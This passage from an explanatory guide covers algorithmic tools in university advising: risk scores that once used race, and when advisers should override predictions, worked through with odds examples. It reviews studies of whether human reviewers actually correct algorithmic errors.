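Some commercial systems used race as an explicit input until quite recently. In 2021 the reporter Todd Feathers revealed that more than 500 American universities used the risk algorithms in Navigate, software from the company EAB. EAB trained each university's model on between two and more than ten years of results from that university's past students. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops Race from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reports that models at the four large public universities whose figures the investigation obtained gave Black students high risk scores at two to four times the rate for white students.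 Most of the universities that the investigation examined used race as an input, and several treated it as a "high impact predictor".

These figures measure how often the software flagged each group, not how often it was wrong. If Black students at a university left at twice the rate of white students, an accurate model would flag them more often. Using race as an input is still objectionable, because it gives two students with identical records different scores, and because the university's own failures may have contributed to the difference in leaving rates.

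Texas A&M University responded by asking EAB to remove race from its future models, and the university stopped showing risk scores to advisers, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Race Used as Factor for Student Risk Algorithm*. The other universities named in the original investigation did not answer The Markup's follow-up questions. The episode is more than five years old, so a college shouldn't assume its current software works the same way. It should ask the vendor for the list of inputs and for error rates by group.

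An adviser who reviews flags one at a time has almost no chance of noticing unequal error rates. Any single flag might be correct, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many predictions with what later happened to the students. In AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, Gándara recommends that staff who use the predictions be trained about possible bias. Training could make advisers more willing to question a score, but they still wouldn't know which flags are wrong. If they compensated by dismissing more flags for Black students, they would also dismiss flags for some students who need help, so the people who choose and configure the software have to correct the unequal error rates.

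### The right student but the wrong help

A risk score can be correct and still lead to a useless response. Schechtman and colleagues cite earlier research showing that accurately predicting an outcome isn't enough to choose the action that would improve it. Their advisers' notes include examples of this problem. One student had lost their place in every course because of an unpaid bill, and had not been attending because they had no books. Another missed an advising appointment and was dealing with a financial-aid refund that had gone to the wrong bank. A model might correctly flag both students, but an automatic invitation to tutoring would help neither.

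Where advisers explained why they had acted, the researchers counted 56 mentions of financial trouble with registration. Only low engagement, such as a missed appointment, had more, with 109.

Chatbots can make a similar mistake even when their answer is correct. In the AdvisorX trial, one question came from a student who might fail a course. Most of the advisers thought the draft was accurate but still wanted to reply themselves. One told Jiang and colleagues that it would be better to find out what had gone wrong during the semester before explaining the procedure. If the student had stopped attending because of a job or an illness, the rules for withdrawing might be the least useful thing to send first.

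Advisers are well placed to notice when a suggested remedy doesn't address a student's problem, if they ask about the cause before accepting the remedy. One warning sign is a recommendation that would be the same for every flagged student. Another is a student who keeps accepting an offer of help but never uses it, which may mean the help doesn't address the problem.

Accuracy figures will not reveal that the advice was wrong. If a student is flagged as likely to leave, receives a pointless invitation to tutoring and then leaves, the college's records will show that the flag was right.

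### Steering students into easier majors

Suppose a model gives a student a 55% chance of graduating in engineering and a 75% chance in business. Software designed to raise graduation rates will recommend business. Both predictions might be accurate, but the student may want to be an engineer and be willing to take the risk, especially if extra teaching in mathematics would improve the odds.

Navigate's scores made this comparison tempting because they estimated a student's risk of dropping out if they stayed in their current major. If the model uses race, or data closely linked to it, the pressure to switch majors will fall more heavily on some groups. The MacArthur Foundation states that such software pushed Black students out of mathematics and science. Schechtman and colleagues, describing the same investigation, mention steering only as a risk. Their wording is safer, since aggregate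 risk scores can't show how many students changed majors because of the software.

An adviser should be suspicious when the only argument for a different major is a better predicted grade or a higher chance of finishing. The adviser should ask what the student wants to do after college and whether the new major leads there, and find out whether support could make the original plan work.

Not all discouraging advice is steering. In one of the Georgia State notes, a student preparing for a nursing degree said they were struggling with mathematics, and the adviser explained the grades the programme required. The student needed to know this then rather than two years later. Such advice becomes steering when the adviser hides an option, exaggerates the risk or presents the easier major as the only sensible choice.

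Human review can fail here because the adviser may share the software's bias toward easier majors. A college that judges both by graduation rates gives the adviser an incentive to recommend the easier route too. If the student switches to business and graduates, the college will count that as a success, and nobody will learn whether the student would have become an engineer. An adviser can protect an individual student, but only a comparison across many students can show whether the software recommends easier majors more often to one group than to another with similar grades.

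### Students in need whom the software never flags

Reviewing flags does not help the students whom the software misses. In an invented example, 150 of a college's 1,000 students will leave. The software flags 20% of the students who will stay and 70% of those who will leave, so it misses 45 students who will leave.

| | Will leave | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 105 | 170 | 275 |
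| Not flagged | 45 | 680 | 725 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

A perfect reviewer would override the 170 wrong flags out of 275 and keep the other 105. Every flag left on the college's list would then be correct, but 45 students, 30% of all those who leave, would still leave without anyone having contacted them. Neither reviewing every flag nor discussing every flag with the student would reach those 45, because they were never flagged.

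Checking the unflagged students at random is slow. Only 45 of the 725 will leave, so an adviser would have to speak to about 16 to find one.

The college could make the software more sensitive instead. Suppose a lower threshold flags 80% of the students who will leave and 30% of those who will stay. The list grows from 275 students to 375, and the number missed falls from 45 to 30. Advisers would have to contact 100 more students to reach 15 more who need help. This is better than choosing at random from the students not already on the list, but it may be worthwhile only if each contact takes little time, since a college already short of advisers could end up giving each student less time.

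Real models may miss more students than the one in this example. In the study by Gándara and colleagues, the models predicted success for most of the white and Asian students who did not finish a degree. A college that relied on those models alone would have offered these students no help. But those models mainly used information from before college, and a system that also uses current grades and attendance should miss fewer students.

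Advisers benefit from a second way of finding students that doesn't depend on the same data. Lecturers notice when someone stops taking part, and the finance office knows who hasn't paid. At Georgia State, advisers called students simply because they had not made an appointment. Different methods can find very different students. At Northumbria University in England, the groups flagged by two methods overlapped only slightly.

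Chatbots also fail some students who need help, and nobody may find out, because a student who gets no useful answer will not appear on any adviser's list. Reanna Carlson, a student at Fresno City College, got accurate information about free food on campus only after accidentally misspelling a word in the question, and reporters at The Markup got the same result when they repeated the test. When they asked Santa Monica College's chatbot about mental health counselling, it at first didn't mention the college's own wellbeing centre, though it now does. Staff can find these gaps by testing the chatbot with common requests for help, worded in several ways, before students have to rely on it.

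## When an adviser should override a recommendation

When an adviser disagrees with a recommendation over a fact or a rule, such as whether a student has met a prerequisite, the adviser should check the source and correct any mistake. When they disagree with a prediction, such as the student's chance of passing a course, they can't look up the answer, so they should override the software only if they have information it didn't have. If the recommendation serves a goal the student doesn't share, the student should decide.

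A single recommendation can raise questions about the facts, the prediction and the student's goals. Suppose a course planner advises a first-year student to put off calculus for a year. The student may have passed a preparatory course elsewhere that is missing from the record. The software may have underestimated the student's chance of passing calculus. The student may also be willing to take a risk that the college would rather avoid. It makes sense to settle the facts first, because an error in the record can distort the prediction, and to discuss the student's goals last, because the student can't weigh a risk without a decent estimate of it.

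### Checking facts and rules

Suppose the planner lists a prerequisite for calculus that the adviser remembers the department dropping last year. The catalogue for the student's year of entry settles the question, however sure the adviser is and however accurate the software usually is. If the catalogue lists the prerequisite, the recommendation stands. Otherwise, the adviser should correct it and report the error so that the next student doesn't get the same advice.

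Written rules don't settle some questions, such as whether a student can count a statistics course from a business school towards a psychology degree. Someone with the authority to decide, usually in the department or the registrar's office, has to answer them. An adviser's guess is not much better than a chatbot's, so the adviser should tell the student that the answer is still open.

Once a missing record has been added, the adviser should run the prediction again. The software can use earlier students' results to calculate the difference a transferred algebra course makes, while the adviser could only estimate it.

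### Broken legs and false exceptions

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overriding a prediction. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, so the forecaster should ignore its prediction.

An adviser has good reason to override a recommendation when they know a fact that is certain, that the software lacks, and that obviously affects the outcome. Advisers sometimes learn such facts. For example, the software may rate a student with excellent grades as almost certain to return next year, when the student has just told the adviser that they have accepted a place at another university.

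Without further facts about a student, the rate among similar students is usually the best estimate available. An adviser who rejects a 45% estimate because every student is different still has to act on some estimate. Gordon Allport, a psychologist of Meehl's time, thought it a fallacy to say that a particular young offender had an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of offenders from similar homes did so. He was right that the figure describes a group, but his objection doesn't give an adviser a better estimate for the individual.

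Research has mostly found formulas more accurate than human judgement. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) combined 67 studies, spanning 56 years, that compared mental health practitioners' predictions with statistical ones. The statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in the most rigorous group of studies. The gap varied with the type of prediction and how much information the practitioners had, so it may be different for advisers.

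A decisive fact that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg, would still justify an exception, even if formulas do better on average. But people think they have found such a fact more often than they have. Meehl, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, reviewed the evidence again in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula did so too often, making more wrong changes than right ones.

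Advisers can easily make the mistake of raising a student's estimated chance of passing just because the student seems keen. Enthusiasm should change the estimate only if keen students pass more often than others with similar records, and by enough to matter. Suppose a student with a 45% chance of passing calculus seems keen and promises to work hard. Many of the earlier students with similar records were keen too, and the 45% already reflects how they did.

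Exceptions can also be unfair. Schechtman and colleagues mention research on a risk score for defendants awaiting trial in Kentucky, where judges overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Something similar could happen in advising if staff look for excuses for some students but not others. Before accepting a low prediction, an adviser could ask every student the same question, such as whether anything unusual affected their last term.

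### How strong the new fact has to be

An invented case shows how to decide. The software advises a student to delay calculus because it puts the chance of passing at 45%. Passing now would be worth 1 to the student, because it opens up the next mathematics course. Failing would cost 1.5, because the student would have to repeat the course with a poor grade on the record. Delaying is worth 0. If p is the chance of passing, the average value of taking the course now is:

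p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1.5 = 2.5p − 1.5

This is positive only when p is above 0.6, so the student should take calculus now if the chance of passing is above 60%. At 45%, the software's advice to delay is right.

Suppose a student tells an adviser about a hospital stay last term, from which they have fully recovered. The software has the poor grades from that term but not the reason for them.

The simplest way to add a new fact to a prediction is to use odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 45% chance of passing means odds of 45 to 55, or about 0.82. If taking the hospital stay into account triples the odds, they rise to about 2.45, which is a 71% chance of passing, so the adviser should override the recommendation.

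The factor of three means that students who passed calculus were three times as likely to have been in hospital the term before as students who failed. Suppose that, of 1,000 earlier students with the same record as this one, 450 passed and 550 failed. If 6% of those who passed and 2% of those who failed had been in hospital, that makes 27 who passed and 11 who failed, so 71% of the hospitalized students (27 of 38) passed. If the share among those who failed had been 4%, 22 of them would have been in hospital, the factor would be 1.5, and the chance of passing would be 55% (27 of 49).

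| Effect of the hospital stay on the odds | Chance of passing | Average value of taking calculus now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | −0.38 | Delay |
| Multiplies them by 1.5 | 55% | −0.12 | Delay |
| Multiplies them by 3 | 71% | +0.28 | Take it now |

With a factor of 1.5, the adviser's information is true and relevant, and the student's prospects are better than the software estimated, but the recommendation is still right. Advisers could easily mistake a good reason for raising an estimate for a good reason to change the decision.

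Advisers will rarely have the figures to calculate the factor, but they can work out how large it needs to be. A 60% chance means odds of 1.5, and 1.5 divided by 0.82 is about 1.8, so the adviser only has to judge whether the hospital stay nearly doubles the odds. Six weeks in hospital before the exams might well do so, while two nights at the start of term probably wouldn't. If the software had put the chance at 20%, the new fact would have to multiply the odds by six, which few facts would do.

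The threshold for following a recommendation is much lower when it is only to offer help. Suppose a flagged student has an estimated 30% chance of leaving, and the college thinks a phone call is worthwhile for any student above 5%. The adviser learns that the student's absences were due to flu, which cuts the odds of leaving to a quarter of what they were. The chance falls to about 10%, so the adviser should still call. An adviser therefore needs a stronger reason to drop a student from a list for help than to let a student attempt a course the system advised against.

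### Facts that the software has already used

The calculation works only if the software has not already used the new fact. Suppose the software gives another student a 65% chance of passing calculus and recommends taking it. The adviser notices a weak placement test score, decides that it halves the odds, and lowers the estimate to 48%. The adviser then tells the student to wait. But the software had already used the placement score to arrive at 65%, so the adviser has counted the same fact twice and overridden a sound recommendation.

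Information can also overlap in less obvious ways. The software might record that a student withdrew from two courses halfway through the term, but not that the student was in hospital. If students who withdrew this way often did well later, the model may already have raised its estimate, and the hospital stay will then add less than the adviser expects. The right factor is the one for students whose records are otherwise the same, which is why the example used 1,000 students with the same record.

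A study by Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues, whose summary is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also didn't allow for the overlap between what they knew and what the AI had used. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have them work together.

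An adviser and a program that look at the same transcript don't provide two independent opinions, so the adviser shouldn't become much more confident when they agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to allow for this overlap "correlation neglect". In the paper's mathematical model, the benefit of an AI recommendation depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

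Advisers need to know what data the software uses so that they don't count the same fact twice. A list of inputs next to the score would often be enough. If neither the college nor the vendor can supply one, an adviser should be cautious about adjusting a score for grades, attendance or financial aid, because the software probably has that data already. It is much less likely to have data about a bereavement or a new job.

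### Splitting the difference

When their estimate differs from the software's, many people choose one in between. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) calls this naïve advice weighting when the person gives the algorithm the same weight every time, whether or not they have information that it lacks.

An adviser who always settles on the midpoint between the software's estimate and their own will sometimes give the software too little weight and sometimes too much. Suppose the software gives a student a 45% chance of passing calculus, and the adviser, who has no outside information but tends to be optimistic, puts it at 80%. The midpoint is 62.5%, so the adviser overrides the recommendation for no good reason. Now suppose the software gives another student a 95% chance of returning next year, but the adviser knows that this student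 has accepted a place elsewhere and puts the chance at 5%. The midpoint is 50%, although the adviser should have ignored the software almost completely.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people predicted the demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. The participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, using a constant weight, and this raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants who could see which data the algorithm used were better at judging when to depart from it, and their error fell by 25%. They didn't need to know how the algorithm worked. In a third, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only when they had information it lacked, and error fell by 34%.

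The participants in these experiments were predicting sales, not advising students, and had nobody to talk to. Still, the experiments are good evidence for the rule that an adviser should override a prediction only because of outside information, since following a similar rule made people more accurate.

People still combine their own judgement with AI advice now that AI is familiar. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts and revised them after receiving advice. When they had a single adviser, they gave a weight of about 0.65 to advice from what the researchers call enterprise AI, and 0.55 to advice from either personal AI or a human expert. On a different measure, the weights for personal AI and the human expert were 0.41 and 0.44. These are averages across many forecasts, so they don't show whether people relied less on the advice when they knew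 more themselves.

Colleges can discourage averaging by asking advisers how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for information it lacks, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares these two approaches and proves that, because human judgement contains random error, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions. An adviser who considers only the hospital stay has far less to misjudge than one who estimates the chance of passing from scratch and has to judge the student's grades, test scores and everything else again.

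### What advisers at Georgia State acted on

The override rule assumes that advisers have useful outside information and act on it. The most detailed evidence comes from the Georgia State trial, which raised graduation rates. Schechtman and colleagues read the advisers' notes and ran a statistical test on the actions that advisers had recorded.

The trial randomly assigned 520 new students to specially trained advisers and 517 to ordinary advising. Five trained advisers worked on it over four years, three at a time. They logged 5,269 meetings, ticked what they had done on a list of 20 actions, and added comments on 1,888 of the meetings.

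#### Three conditions for expertise

Schechtman and colleagues call an adviser's action "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions. It must improve the student's outcome. The adviser must have chosen it because of relevant outside information. And it must help a student in the circumstances that information describes more than it would help a similar student in other circumstances.

The schedule for the student who needed classrooms close together met all three conditions if it improved the student's grades. The adviser acted on a health condition that was missing from the software's data, and the same schedule would have done little for a classmate who walks easily. By contrast, recommending a course in which everybody gets top marks may help a student, but it requires no insight into that student.

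The definition can be written in terms of probabilities. For students with the same records, let u stand for the outside fact, and let the gain from an action be the chance of success with the action minus the chance without it. The conditions are then:

- The gain is above zero for students with u.
- u makes the adviser more likely to take the action.
- The gain is larger for students with u than for students without it.

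#### The swap test

Nobody can observe the same student both with and without an adviser's action, so the researchers looked for an indirect sign of expertise. They first paired students who had almost identical records when they enrolled, including age, school grades, admission test scores and family finances. They left out race, as Georgia State's early-warning system does.

Suppose an adviser warned one student in a pair about slow progress and didn't warn the other. The researchers swapped the two entries with a probability of one half, so the data might record the warning under the wrong student. They did this for hundreds of pairs at once and repeated the process 1,000 times. Then they compared how closely the real and shuffled actions matched the students' later results.

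If advisers' choices had no connection with results beyond what the enrolment records explain, shuffling the choices should make no systematic difference to how well they match the results. If the real choices match better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the advisers knew something that wasn't in the records, their actions changed the results, or both.

An adviser's action can also reflect expertise when it is linked to poor results. Advisers may take an action mainly with students in trouble, who then do worse than others even if the action helps them. The researchers therefore tested for links to both better and worse results, and adjusted for the number of tests.

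Removing students with missing data left 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Five of the 20 actions had a statistically significant link with results. In the table, GPA means grade point average, which normally runs from 0 to 4.

| Adviser's action | Times recorded | Result that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Developed or reviewed the degree plan | 1,810 | A GPA of 3.5 or more that term |
| Discussed a recommended schedule | 1,601 | Enrolment in the next term |
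| Told the student to make an appointment | 1,035 | A GPA below 3.5 that term |
| Warned about progress towards the degree | 666 | A GPA below 3.5 that term |
| Advised the student to correct their schedule | 503 | A GPA below 3.5 that term |

These five actions account for 5,615 of the 8,385 that advisers recorded. Schechtman and colleagues therefore estimate that advisers plausibly used their expertise to target two-thirds of their actions.

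#### Why two-thirds is an upper estimate

The two-thirds figure counts every use of an action that passed the test, but the test can't show which uses involved any expertise. Passing also doesn't prove that an action was expertly targeted. Expert targeting should produce a link between the action and results, given enough data, but other things can produce the same link.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of actions and results can never establish on their own whether an adviser has expertise. Their proof constructs two situations that produce identical data, which can be illustrated with 800 students. In the first situation, 400 students have a problem that only the adviser knows about. The adviser helps all of them, and they all succeed. The adviser also helps 200 of the others, chosen at random, and 100 of those succeed. In the second situation, the adviser has no special knowledge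 and helps 600 students at random, of whom 500 succeed. No student succeeds without help in either situation. The college records 600 students helped and 500 successes in both, but only the first adviser showed any expertise.

A student's own request can also explain the link between an adviser's action and enrolment. Advisers gave a reason for discussing a recommended schedule in 243 comments, and each time it was that the student had asked. A student who asks about next term's courses is probably planning to come back anyway, so it isn't surprising that these discussions predict enrolment. Schedules and degree plans together make up about 60% of the 5,615 actions. Advisers gave a reason for degree plans in only six comments, far too few to show what they were thinking.

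The test has another limit that matters a lot for anyone who uses early-warning software. The researchers matched students on what the university knew when they enrolled, not on grades from later terms. An adviser could therefore pass the test by noticing a student's bad first-year grades and telling the student to make an appointment, although the software would normally have those grades too. Some of what the test counts as possible expertise may be information the software already gives the adviser.

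Without the trial's risk scores, the study also can't show that the advisers corrected the software, or even how often they disagreed with it. The advisers' notes don't fill this gap. One adviser's notes mention reviewing the software's markers or similar benchmarks 495 times, but those of the other two advisers the researchers compared mention it only five times in total.

Some of the results are also fragile. When the researchers included students whose transfer status was missing, warnings about progress and schedule corrections no longer passed the test, while two other actions did. The link between appointments and low grades held up best, remaining after this change and at every GPA threshold they tried. In the comments, advisers mostly told students to make an appointment because they had missed one or never booked one, and good software could detect that too.

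#### What the notes add

The advisers' notes are better evidence of judgement than the two-thirds figure, because they record reasons. One student felt uncomfortable in a mathematics course and wanted to take it in the summer instead. The adviser agreed to the withdrawal, partly because the student had already taken two summer courses. Another student wanted a break from mathematics, but needed more credits to stay on track and gave no stronger reason. The adviser urged this student to take the course, and the student agreed.

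A third student scored 40% in the first economics exam and admitted to not having studied. The adviser accepted the withdrawal because credits earned at school kept the student on schedule, but warned that another withdrawal would mean summer classes. All three students wanted to avoid a course, and the advice depended on the reasons they gave and the consequences of a delay. A grade prediction alone would have included neither.

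The researchers also found 81 cases in which an adviser had clearly adapted a recommended schedule to the student. They think this is a serious undercount, because they counted only cases where the adviser explicitly linked the change to something about the student.

The notes match the test results fairly well, with one exception. Advisers gave much the same reasons for adjusting a student's balance of courses as for correcting a schedule, but only schedule corrections passed the test. The researchers suspect that advisers used the two labels inconsistently.

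Given these results, advisers should be fairly confident about choosing a different kind of help for a student, but less confident about deciding that a flagged student needs none.

### Advisers who see grade predictions

Georgia State's data don't show how advisers respond when they see a prediction. *Impressions and Strategies of Academic Advisors* (Méndez et al., 2023) studied advisers who used a grade-prediction tool while planning students' terms. According to the summary in *AI-Augmented Advising* (Lekan and Pardos, 2025), the advisers relied mainly on their own experience but spent longer with the tool when the student had weaker results.

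Spending more time on weaker students seems sensible, since they are more likely to fail if they choose the wrong course. Relying on experience is harder to defend. Advisers learn from experience what usually happens to similar students, but a model trained on thousands of past students often predicts this more accurately. Experience is valuable when it gives an adviser information missing from the records, for example that a course has a new lecturer and a much harder exam this year. An adviser who overrides a predicted grade should be able to name a fact of this kind.

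### Suggested majors and the student's goals

Unlike a prediction, a suggested major often never turns out to be right or wrong. Lekan and Pardos ran an early test of what happens when advisers and a language model disagree about which major to suggest. They asked 33 Berkeley students who had not yet chosen a major about their interests, favourite courses and career ideas. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 recommended one of 111 majors for each student, and 25 professional advisers made their own recommendations from the same answers.

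The advisers and the model chose the same major for 11 of the 33 students. Even so, the advisers rated the model's recommendations and reasoning 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the two majors were closely related in many of the disagreements. One adviser praised the model's suggestion of bioengineering, which the adviser had not thought of because they worked with students from another school of the university.

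An agreement rate of one-third doesn't mean the model was wrong two-thirds of the time. Only one adviser considered each student, so nobody knows how often two advisers would have agreed. The students also didn't say which major they preferred, although they were best placed to judge.

Lekan and Pardos also tested whether the model's answer influenced the advisers. Advisers who saw it before making their own choice agreed with it for six of 16 students (38%), compared with five of 17 (29%) for advisers who chose first. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.31). The study was too small to show whether advisers follow the AI, and the model is now more than three years old.

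The model's recommendations also depended on students' backgrounds, which should make an adviser cautious. When the researchers added each student's gender, ethnicity and whether a parent had worked in science or technology, the model changed its recommendation for ten of the 33 students. For one African-American woman, it changed from history to African American Studies, while her adviser had suggested political science. The model's overall rate of agreement with advisers stayed at 33%, so a college that looked only at that rate would have missed these changes.

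Nine of the advisers' comments described the recommendations as too simple, and nine suggested that the AI should ask the student more questions instead of just giving an answer. One adviser said the model had overlooked the value of an English degree after graduation. More data about past students wouldn't resolve a disagreement like this, because the answer depends on what the student wants from a degree.

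The calculus case shows how a student's goals can change the right decision even when everyone accepts the prediction. The 60% threshold assumes that failing is 1.5 times as bad as passing is good. For a student who would lose a scholarship, failing might be 3 times as bad as passing is good, which raises the threshold to 75%. That student should delay calculus even after accounting for the hospital stay raises the estimated chance of passing to 71%. If a student would be happy to repeat the course, failing might be only half as bad as passing is good. The threshold then falls to 33%, so taking calculus now is reasonable even at the software's original estimate of 45%.

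Neither the adviser nor the software can choose these values for the student. But the adviser can make sure the student knows what failing would involve, including any effect on funding, visas or later courses, since students often know less about these consequences than about their own ambitions.

Predictions can also distort a student's choice by drawing attention to whatever the software measures. In *Showing Academic Performance Predictions during Term Planning* (2021), Méndez and colleagues found signs that students who saw predicted grades might focus too much on getting the highest ones and too little on their workload. A student might choose four courses with good predicted grades, then discover that all of them have weekly lab reports. An adviser who shows a student a predicted grade should therefore also ask how many hours the student has to study.

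Another of the Georgia State notes concerns a student who wanted to transfer to Georgia Tech, a nearby university, and planned to take 18 credits in one term to qualify sooner. Helping with this plan would not serve the purpose of software designed to keep students enrolled. The adviser explained that some of the student's computer science courses would not transfer and that the student needed to find out which ones would. This corrected a possible mistake about the rules without trying to change the student's goal.

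An adviser can let the student decide and still argue for a safer choice, as the adviser at Georgia State did with the student who wanted a break from mathematics. A student can't ignore a prerequisite or a credit limit, because only the university can waive those rules. But if the rules allow a choice and the student understands the risk, the adviser should change the recommendation to fit the student's decision. The adviser should also record the student's preference as the reason, so that nobody later counts the change as a software error.

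## Whether reviewers correct the software's errors

Reviewers overlook some of the software's errors and reject some correct recommendations. Human review makes advice more accurate only if it removes more errors than it adds. Studies of reviewers in other fields, such as bail and child protection, have found both outcomes.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. In the simplest case, each recommendation has two possible answers, such as "at risk" and "not at risk", so an override always turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Review then reduces errors only if:

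e × catch rate > (1 − e) × false override rate

The left side is the share of all recommendations that reviewers correct, and the right side is the share that they spoil.

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, so e is 5%. Advisers with a catch rate of 60% correct 30 of them. If they also override 30 of the 950 good recommendations, or about 3.2%, the total number of errors stays at 50. Even a false override rate of 5% would mean wrongly overriding about 48 good recommendations, which would raise the total to about 68.

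This margin shrinks as the software improves, because advisers have fewer errors to correct and more good recommendations they might wrongly override. The table uses an assumed catch rate of 60% throughout.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors corrected per 1,000 | False override rate above which review adds errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 15.0% |
| 10% | 60 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 30 | 3.2% |
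| 2% | 12 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 6 | 0.6% |

The adviser in the first invented example caught half of the wrong risk flags and overrode a tenth of the right ones. This clearly reduced the number of errors because more than half of the flags were wrong. If the same adviser reviewed 1,000 course recommendations of which only 5% were wrong, they would correct 25 errors and add 95, raising the total from 50 to 120.

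An adviser who overrides at random rejects wrong and right recommendations at the same rate, which helps only if more than half of them are wrong. An adviser who ignores the software has a catch rate equal to their own accuracy and a false override rate equal to their own error rate, provided their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. In that case, review helps only if the adviser is more accurate than the software. A less accurate adviser can help only by overriding selectively, when something suggests that a particular recommendation is wrong.

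The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, but in advising they often aren't. In the risk-flag example, the adviser removed 40 wrong flags but also dropped seven students who needed help. If dropping one of those students is more than about six times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the review did harm even though it made the list more accurate. Unequal errors may favour review of degree plans, because a wrong plan can set a student back a term, while wrongly questioning a good one may take an hour of checking. Review could therefore still be worthwhile if advisers questioned far more than 3.2% of the good plans.

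Advisers also have more than two possible degree plans to choose from. An adviser may replace a wrong plan with another wrong one, in which case the catch rate overstates how often advisers correct errors. But replacing a good plan with another good one does little harm.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments expect far too much of human review. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, most of them passed or proposed laws. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that staff must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

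Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that most research suggests people can't do the checking the policies call for. People accept wrong advice and reject good advice, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations of how the software reached its answer can make people trust wrong answers more. When police in London used live facial recognition, they judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

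It is not very surprising when reviewers fail to correct the software's errors. Organisations usually adopt prediction software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green points out that judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

The second flaw is that promising human review makes it easier to adopt bad software and to blame junior staff when it fails. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that made the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed the investigation. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

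Virginia Tech's rule that advisers remain fully responsible for their decisions is reasonable when software drafts an email, because the adviser can read and correct the draft. The rule would be much less reasonable for a risk score if the adviser can't see how often the score is wrong or for which students.

Green advises fixing or abandoning software that needs frequent overrides. The formula partly supports this. Review is most likely to reduce errors when the software is poor, but a college whose software is wrong a fifth of the time would usually do better to improve it than to pay advisers to correct its errors. In every 1,000 recommendations, the advisers would correct 120 of the 200 errors and leave the other 80.

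But the evidence Green cites mixes reviewers who accept everything, and so have a low catch rate, with reviewers who interfere too much, and so have a high false override rate. A warning about automation bias might help the first group but make the second worse. Green also acknowledges that child-protection staff in one American county overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and leaves open how far human review can improve.

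### Reviewers with nothing to add

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested people who had only the information the software had. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich with an average age of 24, predicted how American high school pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test. Each of the 20 profiles listed nine facts about a pupil, such as favourite subject, family background and how many friends were not going to college. The participants received a prediction from either a statistical model or another person, and the researchers matched the two sources so that their predictions were almost identical.

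Some participants had to submit the software's prediction unchanged, while 184 others could adjust it first and did so 63% of the time. Those who could adjust it were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 for those who could not, so their adjustments made the predictions slightly worse.

Participants also failed to focus their adjustments on the worst predictions. Sele and Chugunova classed the least accurate quarter of predictions, which were wrong by at least 26 points, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the others, and their adjustments to the large errors were smaller. If an adjustment counts as an override and a large error as a wrong recommendation, participants overrode a smaller share of wrong recommendations (the catch rate) than of correct ones (the false override rate). A reviewer with those rates could help only if more than half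 of the recommendations were wrong.

The participants had little chance of doing better, because the profiles did not show which pupils were exceptions and the researchers gave them no feedback to learn from during the task.

The people who could adjust the predictions also rated their confidence in them higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41 for those who couldn't. A college therefore shouldn't take advisers' confidence in their reviews as evidence that the reviews work.

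Professional reviewers did not do much better in a European Commission experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers paid each participant according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

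About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants less likely to follow the system. They followed the generic and fair AIs equally often. They slightly favoured women without AI but favoured men with the generic AI. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias by nationality.

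Gaudeul and colleagues don't regard this as automation bias, because participants followed the advice only loosely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they often chose the lower-graded one. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had, but participants with the AI earned no more than those without it. They also failed to resist the discriminatory part of its advice.

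The participants made artificial choices for a few euros and never met the applicants. But the result is a warning to any college that hopes to use a risk model with race as an input and rely on advisers to correct for it. In interviews after the experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An adviser whose college wants higher graduation rates may feel the same pressure.

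### Judges who override risk scores

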